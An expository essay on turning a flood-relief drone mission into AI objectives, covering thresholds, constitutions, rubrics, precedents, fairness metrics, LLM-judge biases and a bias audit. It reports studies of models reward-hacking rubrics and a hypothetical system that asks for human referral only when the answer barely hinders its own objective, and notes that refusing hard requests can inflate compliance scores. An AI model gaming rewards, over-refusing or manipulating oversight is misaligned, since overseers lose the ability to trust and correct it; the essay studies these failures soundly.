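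The engineers could add a defeater for storms, but it would cover only the excuses they had thought of. Also, if North is easier to supply, the software will send exactly 125 parcels to South and the rest to North. The engineers chose this threshold to mark the point at which neglect becomes inexcusable, but optimisation makes it determine how much help South gets.

Dignity is just as hard to write as a formula. The engineers might try to protect it by allowing at most ten people within 20 metres of a drop. The fleet could meet that limit by dropping everything at three in the morning, leaving patients to search the mud by torchlight.

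### The case for writing the number anyway

Without a threshold, a coordinator who sends ten parcels to South can claim that she has not abandoned it, and no assessor can prove her wrong. Residents who distrust her may prefer a crude rule that she must follow rather than a subtle standard that she interprets. American courts recognise a similar danger. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that judges can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement.

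Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, apply this objection to the people and models who judge which of two AI answers is better. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that he feels tired and can't concentrate. One principle might require the chatbot to be accurate, another to refer him to an expert, and a third to reduce his anxiety. The better answer depends on which principle takes priority, and the recorded choice doesn't show which one did. Judges in court have similar discretion, but they are bound by precedent and review, and their decisions spread slowly. A model can repeat one questionable interpretation in millions of conversations. In the two safety datasets they studied, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. They warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of admirable principles creates a false impression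 of compliance.

A threshold protects people against an interpreter who acts in bad faith, and a standard protects them against cases nobody foresaw. The relief team has reason to fear both dangers, so relying on only a threshold or only a standard would be unwise.

### Why preferences may not be enough

It may seem that the coordinator could avoid defining abandonment by simply choosing between plans, so that software can learn from her choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. They divide the usual approach into four claims and reject them all:

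- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences.
- A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

They object to the first claim mainly because people construct preferences from reasons, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. Suppose the coordinator prefers plan B, which sends 225 parcels to each district, to plan A. A boat then brings medicine for 200 patients in South. If she chose B because the districts have equal claims, the fleet should now send 125 parcels to South and 325 to North, so that each district has medicine for 325 people. If she chose B because she had promised South 225 parcels, the fleet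 should still send 225. Her original choice fits both reasons, so software given only that choice can't determine what she would want now.

Against the second claim, they argue that people whose values are incommensurable can rationally leave some options unranked, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. Against the third, they point out that one person's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts. They reject the fourth because adding up preferences can hide disagreements about what is right.

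Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good dispatcher, for instance, would not reveal who takes which medicine, even to a curious coordinator. They also suggest modelling human decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options separately by each value, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and then choose an action.

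They accept that reward functions are useful for their compactness, and that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Planning routes for the drones may well be such a task. Their alternative also leaves much of the translation undone, because people can disagree about what makes a good dispatcher as easily as about which plan they prefer. A negotiated standard has the advantage of coming with reasons, which residents can challenge and engineers can apply when a boat arrives.

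### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. Some of the paper's more than 30 authors also wrote the earlier critique, so it is not independent support for the argument.

One objection to utility functions and preference orderings is that they mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who scrolls through social media for three hours may enjoy it or may be unable to stop, but the recorded choice is the same. An ordering also cannot record why a person values something, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. When people disagree about free speech, their rankings show only a difference in taste, even if each side has arguments that the other could answer.

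Ordinary text can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think it has too little structure for reliable reasoning. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to "be helpful to users", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, and explaining the ideas without solving the problems could all count as helpful. If the chatbot chooses badly, engineers may not know which word it misinterpreted, and adding "but be safe" might make it refuse all medical questions. Text can also contain slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or only loyalty to a group.

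They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm without deciding which ones people should hold, much as a grammar restricts sentences. The restrictions can take four forms:

- **Content or format.** A model might accept only things that are part of living well, and exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth.
- **Connection to practice.** A norm might count only if a community really follows or accepts it.
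- **Fitness.** A principle might have to serve a recognised purpose of norms, such as letting people with different interests live together on terms they can justify to one another.
- **Improvement.** A new value might have to correct an error or omission in an old one.

The best-developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, and software combines these judgements into a graph that shows which values the group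 considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is a striking level of agreement on such a divisive subject, but it measures whether people accept the procedure. The method doesn't include getting a chatbot to act on the winning values. The interviewer may also lead people towards uncontroversial answers. A believer who values obedience to scripture for its own sake could complain that the method had filtered out her value as ideology. "Trusted mentors" still has an open texture, since someone has to decide whether it includes an older cousin. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

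### How people fill the gaps in a contract

People can work together with instructions that leave a great deal out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither side expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify every condition. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately and expect to renegotiate, or let a court decide, once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in a reward function are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

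Suppose a worker earns a fee for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. She walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. The worker knows her contract has implied terms. If she ignores them, a court might make her pay, her employer might dismiss her, and she might feel ashamed.

These terms depend on circumstances, so engineers can't simply copy them into the robot. The vase may not matter if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and time is short, but it may matter a great deal if the patients believe that breaking it would anger their gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect that any robust solution will require systems to consult norms outside their own reward.

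When they wrote this, no language model could give sensible advice about the vase. Current models can, so they provide much of the common sense that the robot lacked. But the worker also has something to lose if she misreads her contract, and a court can correct her interpretation afterwards. Developers have to build substitutes for these safeguards. The table lists four methods for filling the gaps.

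| Method | How it fills the gaps | What an assessor can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution or model specification | A language model interprets principles that its developers wrote in ordinary language | Whether several judges think a sample of its answers complies |
| Rubric | A model marks each answer against a list of weighted criteria | Every mark, by comparing it with the answer |
| Precedents | The system compares a new case with cases that people have already decided | Whether it still decides the old cases in the same way |
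| Referral | The system stops and asks a named person | When it asked, what the person answered and why |

### Constitutions that models interpret

Anthropic introduced the training method Constitutional AI in 2022. As He and colleagues describe it, developers first prompt a helpful model with harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and the original revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revised answers. In a second phase, a model judges which of two answers better follows a random principle, and these judgements provide the reward for further training. The models therefore interpret each principle many times, without anyone having settled what it means.

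He and colleagues tested how consistent such interpretations are. They gave five openly available models 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution and asked whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Fairly small individual differences could produce this result. If each model independently departed from the usual reading only 13% of the time, at least one of the five would do so in about half of all cases. But one rule, on recognising a right to equality, produced disagreement in over 85% of conversations, which by the same calculation would require each model to depart from the usual reading about a third of the time.

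The models usually disagreed less when the researchers told every model how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly. The researchers tested this on the five most disputed rules, and for some of these, only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement. Models may also agree on a narrow reading that the rule's writers would have rejected, so an assessor still needs to ask those writers about particular cases.

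Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and compared the answers of 12 models. They then used three language models to judge whether five OpenAI models followed the company's own specification. The judges found that all five failed in 9.7% of the cases where the five disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Many of the cases in which all five failed involved contradictions or ambiguities in the specification, so disagreement between models is a useful guide to where it needs work. However, any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

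*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model that was shown a constitution chose the intended answer to 98.3% of 240 multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with the finding of Zhang and colleagues, because they deliberately searched for hard cases, whereas these questions were meant to have answers in the constitution. A constitution can settle many questions and still fail in the situations where people most want guidance.

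Assessors also need to know how much of a rulebook they can test. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including AI companies' specifications and financial regulations. A panel of models judged that a system could comply with or break 489 of them in a single response or action. The share was 68% for the companies' specifications but only 25% for the financial conduct rules, which mostly bind firms. When three different judges scored the same answers, they ranked the tested systems in the same order, but one system's score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessor could therefore say with some confidence which system follows a rulebook better, but not that a system has reached a particular level of compliance, such as 80%. Rhodes and Singer also note that a system can raise its score by refusing difficult requests,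 because their main measure excludes refusals. The work is a workshop paper from a company, so independent replication would be useful.

### Rubrics and how models exploit them

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria with weights. One common version calculates the reward as

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight

Suppose a language model writes messages to tell residents about their deliveries. The relief team gives 3 points for stating the time, 3 for stating the place, 2 for apologising for the delay and 2 for avoiding false promises. The team doesn't yet know when the next drone will come. A message that states the place, apologises and admits that the time is uncertain scores 7 out of 10. A message that states the place, apologises and invents a time scores 8, even if the marker recognises the false promise and withholds those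 2 points. Each criterion is sensible and every mark is correct, but the rubric gives the higher score to the message that leaves residents waiting for a drone nobody has scheduled.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of flaw from mistakes by the marker. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the marker. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the marker had newly credited as training went on. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak marker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

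Using a better marker did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises the study's finding that judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include. The trained model therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, and it could satisfy a safety criterion by adding a standard line about seeing a doctor.

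Researchers are working on several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training that randomly omits some criteria at each step, so that the model never optimises quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. Teams can also compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. A growing difference is a sign that the model is gaming the training judge, though a constant one may only mean that one judge is more generous.

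### Precedents and referral

With precedents, the team doesn't need to define "abandon". The coordinator and representatives of both districts could decide that she did not abandon South during the storm, because she kept in touch, but that stopping flights to punish the mayor was abandonment. If the radio then fails during a second storm, the first decision no longer clearly applies, because it depended on contact. The software should report the case instead of treating all storms alike.

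Common-law courts have long worked this way, and He and colleagues list precedent among the safeguards that AI training lacks. In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed using collections of decided cases to align AI. There is much less evidence on how well this works for AI than for rubrics. Lawyers' experience suggests how people or systems might game it. Almost any case differs from an earlier one in some trivial way, so a planner that gains from ignoring a precedent could describe an inconvenient case as new. An early mistake can also influence many later decisions, so the team should record its reasons and allow people to overturn earlier decisions.

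Referral leaves the decision to a person who can see the particular case. Edelman and colleagues object that asking for clarification only postpones the problem, because the system still needs some idea of what counts as an adequate answer. This is a good objection to a system that asks what "dignity" means, but it is weaker when a drone reports that two families are arguing over a parcel and asks whether to leave it, because the coordinator can answer yes or no.

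The coordinator's workload depends on how often the system asks. If 5% of 450 deliveries raise a question that takes two minutes to answer, she spends 45 minutes a day answering them. If 40% do, she spends six hours and will probably start approving things without looking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask could be a sign of good alignment, but point out that a system could exploit this by asking only when the answer would do little to hinder its own objective. The engineers should therefore write the triggers themselves and keep them outside the planner's control. These arguments are theoretical, so the team would need to test its own arrangement in an exercise before a flood.

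### Do checkable rewards crowd out everything else?

Developers increasingly train language models on problems with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Critics worry that this shifts training towards whatever is easy to check. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed a similar problem among people in 1991, when they found that a strong incentive for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. If schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same problem with a self-driving car whose designers can easily reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers.

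The rubric experiments provide the closest evidence for language models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. They describe the link as correlational, and rubric marks are much less reliable than a check on a mathematical answer. The result supports the worry about rubrics, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics makes a model less tactful. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with and without verifiable rewards and asking people to rate qualities that neither kind of training measured.

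Holmström and Milgrom propose weakening the incentive for the measurable task. This can work for teachers because they usually care about their pupils anyway. It does not change the behaviour of a fleet that earns points only for deliveries, because the same plan still scores highest when the points are halved. The engineers must also reward what they want to protect, even if they can measure it only roughly.

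Suppose a drone earns 1 point per delivery, plus 0.3 if its camera suggests that it waited for a frail patient to reach the parcel. Waiting uses enough battery power for half a delivery, so the drone would lose 0.5 points to gain 0.3, and it never waits. If the engineers cut the delivery reward to 0.5, waiting loses only 0.25 points, and the drone waits. But the unreliable camera signal now has more influence on the fleet's behaviour, which strengthens the incentive to exploit it.

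### Which parts of the mission to formalise

A reasonable rule of thumb is to formalise a requirement if people who understand its purpose would nearly always agree on whether a case meets it, and if the system has no easy way to meet it while defeating that purpose. If either condition fails, the team can still write a formal minimum to rule out the clearest violations, then leave the remaining cases to a named person who records the reasons for each decision.

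The team can try the first test cheaply. Five people, including residents of both districts, could each judge the same 20 invented cases without consulting one another. For the second test, the engineers could let the planning software search for ways to meet the requirement and show the results to the same people. The drone mission might then divide up like this:

| Part of the mission | Treatment |
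|---|---|
| Keep enough charge to fly home | A constraint, with a proof for the assumed winds |
| Keep insulin cool | A temperature limit, which an assessor checks against a logger inside the parcel |
| Abandon no community | A floor of 40% in each district, with precedents and a daily review by residents for everything above it |
| Treat people with dignity | A ban on drops at night, with precedents and referral for disputes at the drop point |
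| Write honest messages to residents | A rubric that flags poor drafts but provides no reward, with a person who approves each message |

The team also has to decide who may depart from the floor. The coordinator should be free to do more for South than the floor requires, but to do less she should need a written reason and the agreement of someone South's residents have chosen. In the storm, she could probably get that agreement over the radio within minutes, but it would be much harder to get if she were punishing the mayor.

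## Checking the whole translation for bias

The drones' specification now contains dozens of decisions by different people. An engineer set a threshold, the coordinator answered questions about crowds, and somebody chose which drop points to put on the map. Even if each decision is reasonable, the result may still favour North, so the team needs to audit the whole translation. The auditors first have to decide what to look for, because people disagree about whether a translation without bias is possible.

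### Can technical choices be free of values?

Many engineers would say that the client supplies the values and the rest of the work is technical. The coordinator decides what she wants, and the engineers find the function that expresses it. If this is right, two competent teams given the same order should arrive at the same objective, and any difference between them is a mistake. Laufer and colleagues observe that people often present optimisation in this way, as an objective approach to conflicting interests.

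In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

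The drones' person detector raises the same problem. Its software estimates the chance p that someone is below, and the drone releases its parcel if p is low enough. Let H be the harm of hitting a person and D the loss from a missed delivery. Releasing the parcel is better when

p × H < (1 − p) × D

An engineer who sets the threshold at 5%, perhaps because that number is familiar from statistics, has made H equal to 19 × D. The drones will behave as if hitting someone were only as bad as 19 missed deliveries, although nobody stated that view.

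The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let other people act on them. This works well for the threshold, which the engineers could leave to the coordinator. But Rudner had already pointed out that whoever reports a probability must decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. In 2000, Heather Douglas added that scientists make such decisions much earlier. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin had counted different numbers of tumours. A scientist who classifies borderline cases as tumours risks a different error from one who doesn't. The drones' engineers face this choice whenever they label a blurred shape in a training image as a person or a bush.

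Douglas thinks values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but must not replace evidence. By her standard, a translation succeeds if the engineers weighed both kinds of error openly and didn't let their hopes change the data.

Iason Gabriel proposed something like a middle course in 2020. People will go on disagreeing about morality, so he looks for principles they could still accept as fair. Woodgate cites his worry that a system built on one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. One procedure Gabriel discusses is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. The translation would then succeed if the people affected could endorse how the team made its choices, even if they had wanted another result.

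A fair procedure may not settle which plan to choose. Behind the veil, a resident who doesn't know her district has a 50% chance of getting medicine under plan A and 45% under plan B. She will choose A if she wants the best chance, and B if she most fears living in the neglected district. Rawls thought that such caution was right in her position, but Harsanyi disagreed.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that a moderate view is still a political position, and that declining to take a side tends to favour whoever is already stronger. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. One is uniform neutrality, which requires a system to give roughly the same answer whatever it knows about the user. Others include refusing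 to answer and presenting every reasonable view. Each has a drawback. For example, a refusal might keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

The value-free view is still right about part of the work. Once the coordinator has said how many missed deliveries would be as bad as hitting someone, an engineer can calculate the threshold, and the answer will be either correct or incorrect. An audit should therefore look for errors in steps like this one and for value choices that were not made by someone with the authority to make them.

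### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Standard statistical tests of fairness conflict with one another, so auditors who use them still have to make such choices. Suppose a model flags patients as urgent so that the drones can serve them first. Suppose also that South has an older population, so 50 of every 100 patients there are urgent, compared with 20 in North.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
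| Urgent patients per 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Patients flagged | 20 | 50 |
| Flags that are correct | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Urgent patients missed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Other patients flagged by mistake | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, and the model misses the same share of urgent patients. But a patient who could safely wait is four times as likely to jump the queue in South. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. If p is the share of people who are urgent (the base rate), v the share of flags that are correct and m the share of urgent patients missed, then

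false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both districts and p differs, the false alarm rates must differ. The team could instead make the error rates equal, so that the model misses 20% of urgent patients and flags 10% of the others in each district. The model would then flag 24 patients in North and 45 in South, and 67% of the flags in North would be correct, compared with 89% in South.

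Chouldechova was writing about the COMPAS reoffending scores. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data they used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the labels are equally accurate and the rates of missed reoffenders are equal, the equation gives a false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. However, the data count arrests, so part of the difference in reoffending rates may come from policing.

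Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Among people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% really are urgent.
- Urgent people have the same average score in both groups.
- People who aren't urgent have the same average score in both groups.

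The proof is short. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of urgent people and y that of everyone else. Then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

For given values of x and y, only one p satisfies this equation. For instance, if x is 0.8 and y is 0.2, p must be 50%, which fits South but not North. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. So the three conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can all nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and that this applies to human judges as well as software.

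They don't recommend any one measure. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the flood example shows why. A missed urgent patient may die, whereas a false alarm wastes a flight, so equal rates of missed patients seem the most important condition for the drones. In a court, a false alarm may keep someone in prison, so equal false alarm rates matter much more there. The coordinator and residents should choose the measure before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the engineers could pick whichever one their system passes.

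### What language models add to the translation

The auditors also need to know where language models helped, because the models may bring their own priorities. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked each of eight models 50 times to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI. They compared the answers with Jakesch and colleagues' survey of AI practitioners and members of the American public. The models' five most frequent choices matched the practitioners' top five exactly, while the public's top five had performance in place of fairness. The models' rankings correlated with the practitioners' at 0.69 to 0.88, but with the public's at only 0.37 to 0.53, which is too low to be statistically significant with 12 values.

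The difference was smaller when the models rated values for particular uses, such as medicine and banking. Five of the eight models' ratings then correlated strongly with the public's. The models also ranked concrete software requirements in ways that didn't match the values they had endorsed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may differ, but a team could easily repeat the test.

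Asking a model to speak for stakeholders is riskier still. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and asked models how proposed rules should change. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched what people had written. Most models agreed most with government commenters, overlapping with up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, where the overlap was as low as 26%. Telling the models to adopt a persona did not solve the problem, so a model playing a resident of South is a poor substitute for consulting actual residents.

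Summaries can also lose minority views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves a minority less well than it represented the rest. Some of this is unavoidable, since a short summary has to give more space to common views. But the team still needs to know that insulin spoils in the heat, even if only 12 of 1,000 residents mention it.

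When a model learns from people's preferences, its starting point matters too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, which score answers during training, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, with a medium-sized difference (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, yet when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest.

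The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. One-word answers are a crude test, and the trained models were small. Still, a relief team could collect a few hundred comparisons at most, so its choice of base model might influence the reward on many points the residents' answers don't cover.

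Models that judge results have biases of a different kind. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic change of verdict in response to irrelevant cues. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested two such cues, the model family that wrote an answer and the order of the answers, in 9,312 comparisons by models from four families. A judge may favour its own family because that family writes better answers, so they compared how different judges rated the same family. Judges still favoured their own by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the verdict reversed in 55.4% of pairs. Random verdicts would reverse half the time, so these judges were responding partly to position.

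Telling an LLM judge who wrote a text can also bias its scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the stated author separately from the real one, using texts of similar quality. In a check that left out two judges, the stated author shifted average scores by 0.47 on the study's scale, while the real author shifted them by 0.08, which could easily be chance.

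Stronger judges do better but still show bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several. Adding more judges may not help, because a majority vote does little to correct mistakes that the judges share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that going from one vote to five raised the small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, though this is a weak test because majority voting helps only judges who are usually right.

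### An audit in five steps

Suppose the auditors receive an early draft of the drones' objective, from before the team added the 40% floor for each district.

The auditors first list each term and number in the draft, along with the stakeholder's statement behind it and the person who set it.

| Term | Statement behind it | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| North's share served counts for two-thirds of the score and South's for one-third | "Get medicine to everyone cut off" | An engineer, from the number of app requests |
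| One flight over a crowd costs as much as 12.5 deliveries | "Without endangering anyone" | The coordinator |
| A drone releases its parcel if the chance of a person below is under 5% | "Without endangering anyone" | An engineer |
| Only landing sites already on the map count as options | None | An engineer |

The log shows an inconsistency. The coordinator thinks flying over a crowd is as bad as losing 12.5 deliveries, but the release threshold implies that hitting someone is only as bad as losing 19. She would almost certainly want a much lower threshold.

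The auditors should also trace from each statement of intent to the terms in the objective. Neither "Abandon no community" nor the residents' request to know when the drone is coming has led to a term. Laufer and colleagues would add the list of options and any approximations to the log, because both can hide value choices. For example, if the planning software stops as soon as it is within 5% of the best total, it may leave out 25 of 500 patients, who could all live in the same village.

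**2. Translating the order again.** A second team writes its own objective from the coordinator's order and the interview notes, without seeing the draft. Running the same language model twice is a poor way to do this. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) had ten models interview a simulated customer and write requirements for a summer camp's software, 30 times each. On average, 44–75% of the requirements in one run had no close match in another run of the same model. Between two students doing the task, 98.6% had no close match. The models covered more of the experts' reference list than the students did, so they are useful for drafting, but people provide a more independent check.

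The first team's draft scores plan A at 0.63, B at 0.45 and C at 0.37, so it ranks them A, B, C. The second team ranks plans by the share served in the worse-off district, which puts B first and ties A with C. The team breaks the tie in favour of A because North is closer to the base, so its ranking is B, A, C.

| Pair | First team | Second team | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | No |
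| A and C | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | B | Yes |

Kendall's tau, the rank correlation behind the alignment coefficient, is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Two random rankings of three plans would score at least that high half the time, so this is weak evidence of agreement, and the disputed pair is much more informative than the coefficient.

The auditors next ask why the teams disagree about A and B. They disagree partly because of a measurement error, since the first team's weights reflect who has a working phone. With equal weights, A and C tie at 0.5, but A still beats B. The teams still disagree about whether reaching 50 more people justifies leaving South with a ninth of North's coverage. Better engineering can't settle that, so the coordinator has to decide it with the residents.

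**3. Sweep the numbers.** The auditors vary each uncertain number over the range that stakeholders would accept and record when the chosen plan changes. In the draft, no weight on the districts selects B, so the form of the objective excludes it. Suppose the coordinator then chooses B and the engineers add a floor. Any floor above 10% and up to 45% selects B, so people needn't agree on whether it should be 20% or 40% while these are the only plans. If changing a number within the accepted range changes the plan, someone must decide its value, and the log should record who did.

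The fourth check is to swap the districts. Both teams ranked A above C, so comparing their rankings gave no reason to question that order. But A and C differ only in which district receives most of the medicine. The first team favoured North because more people there have phones, which is no reason to serve them first. The second team favoured North because flights there are shorter and deliver sooner. That is a better reason, but as a standing rule it would favour North in every tie.

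The auditors can also swap only the district names. This test cannot detect bias in a formula that never uses those names, though such a formula can still disadvantage South through phones or distance, much as the health-care algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race. The test is more useful for checking people and language models that read text. For example, a model might judge each of 200 complaints about missed deliveries twice, with only the district's name changed. If 20 verdicts change and 16 of those favour North, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

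**5. Breaking down the results.** Plan B serves 45% of each district. In North, 400 people in need use the app and 100 don't, while in South 200 do and 300 don't. If the fleet serves the people on its list first, the results differ greatly by phone access, even though they are equal by district.

| | In need | Served | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the app | 600 | 425 | 71% |
| People who don't | 400 | 25 | 6% |

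The auditors should choose the groups in advance, with advice from residents. If they tested 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the tests were independent, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the fleet treated everyone alike.

### Biases that everyone shares

A second translation can reveal only what the two teams see differently. If both teams are engineers from North, they may both overlook the patients outside the flood zone whose pharmacy gave up its stock. The log won't help if nobody interviewed those patients, and a breakdown by district won't show them either. Choosing a language model from another company or country may add less independence than it seems to. For example, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that Chinese LLMs still reflect U.S. values.

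The team can plant errors to estimate how much the audit misses. Someone outside the team could hide ten biases in a copy of the specification, such as a slightly higher weight on North or a missing group of patients. If the auditors find six of the ten, along with 12 real problems, there may be about 20 real problems, eight of them still undiscovered. This assumes that the real biases are as easy to find as the planted ones. The estimate is probably too low, because nobody can plant a bias that they share with the auditors and have never noticed. People outside the teams' circle, including some whom the plan serves badly, are more likely to notice such a bias. The team should show them the log and the results while there is still time to change the objective.
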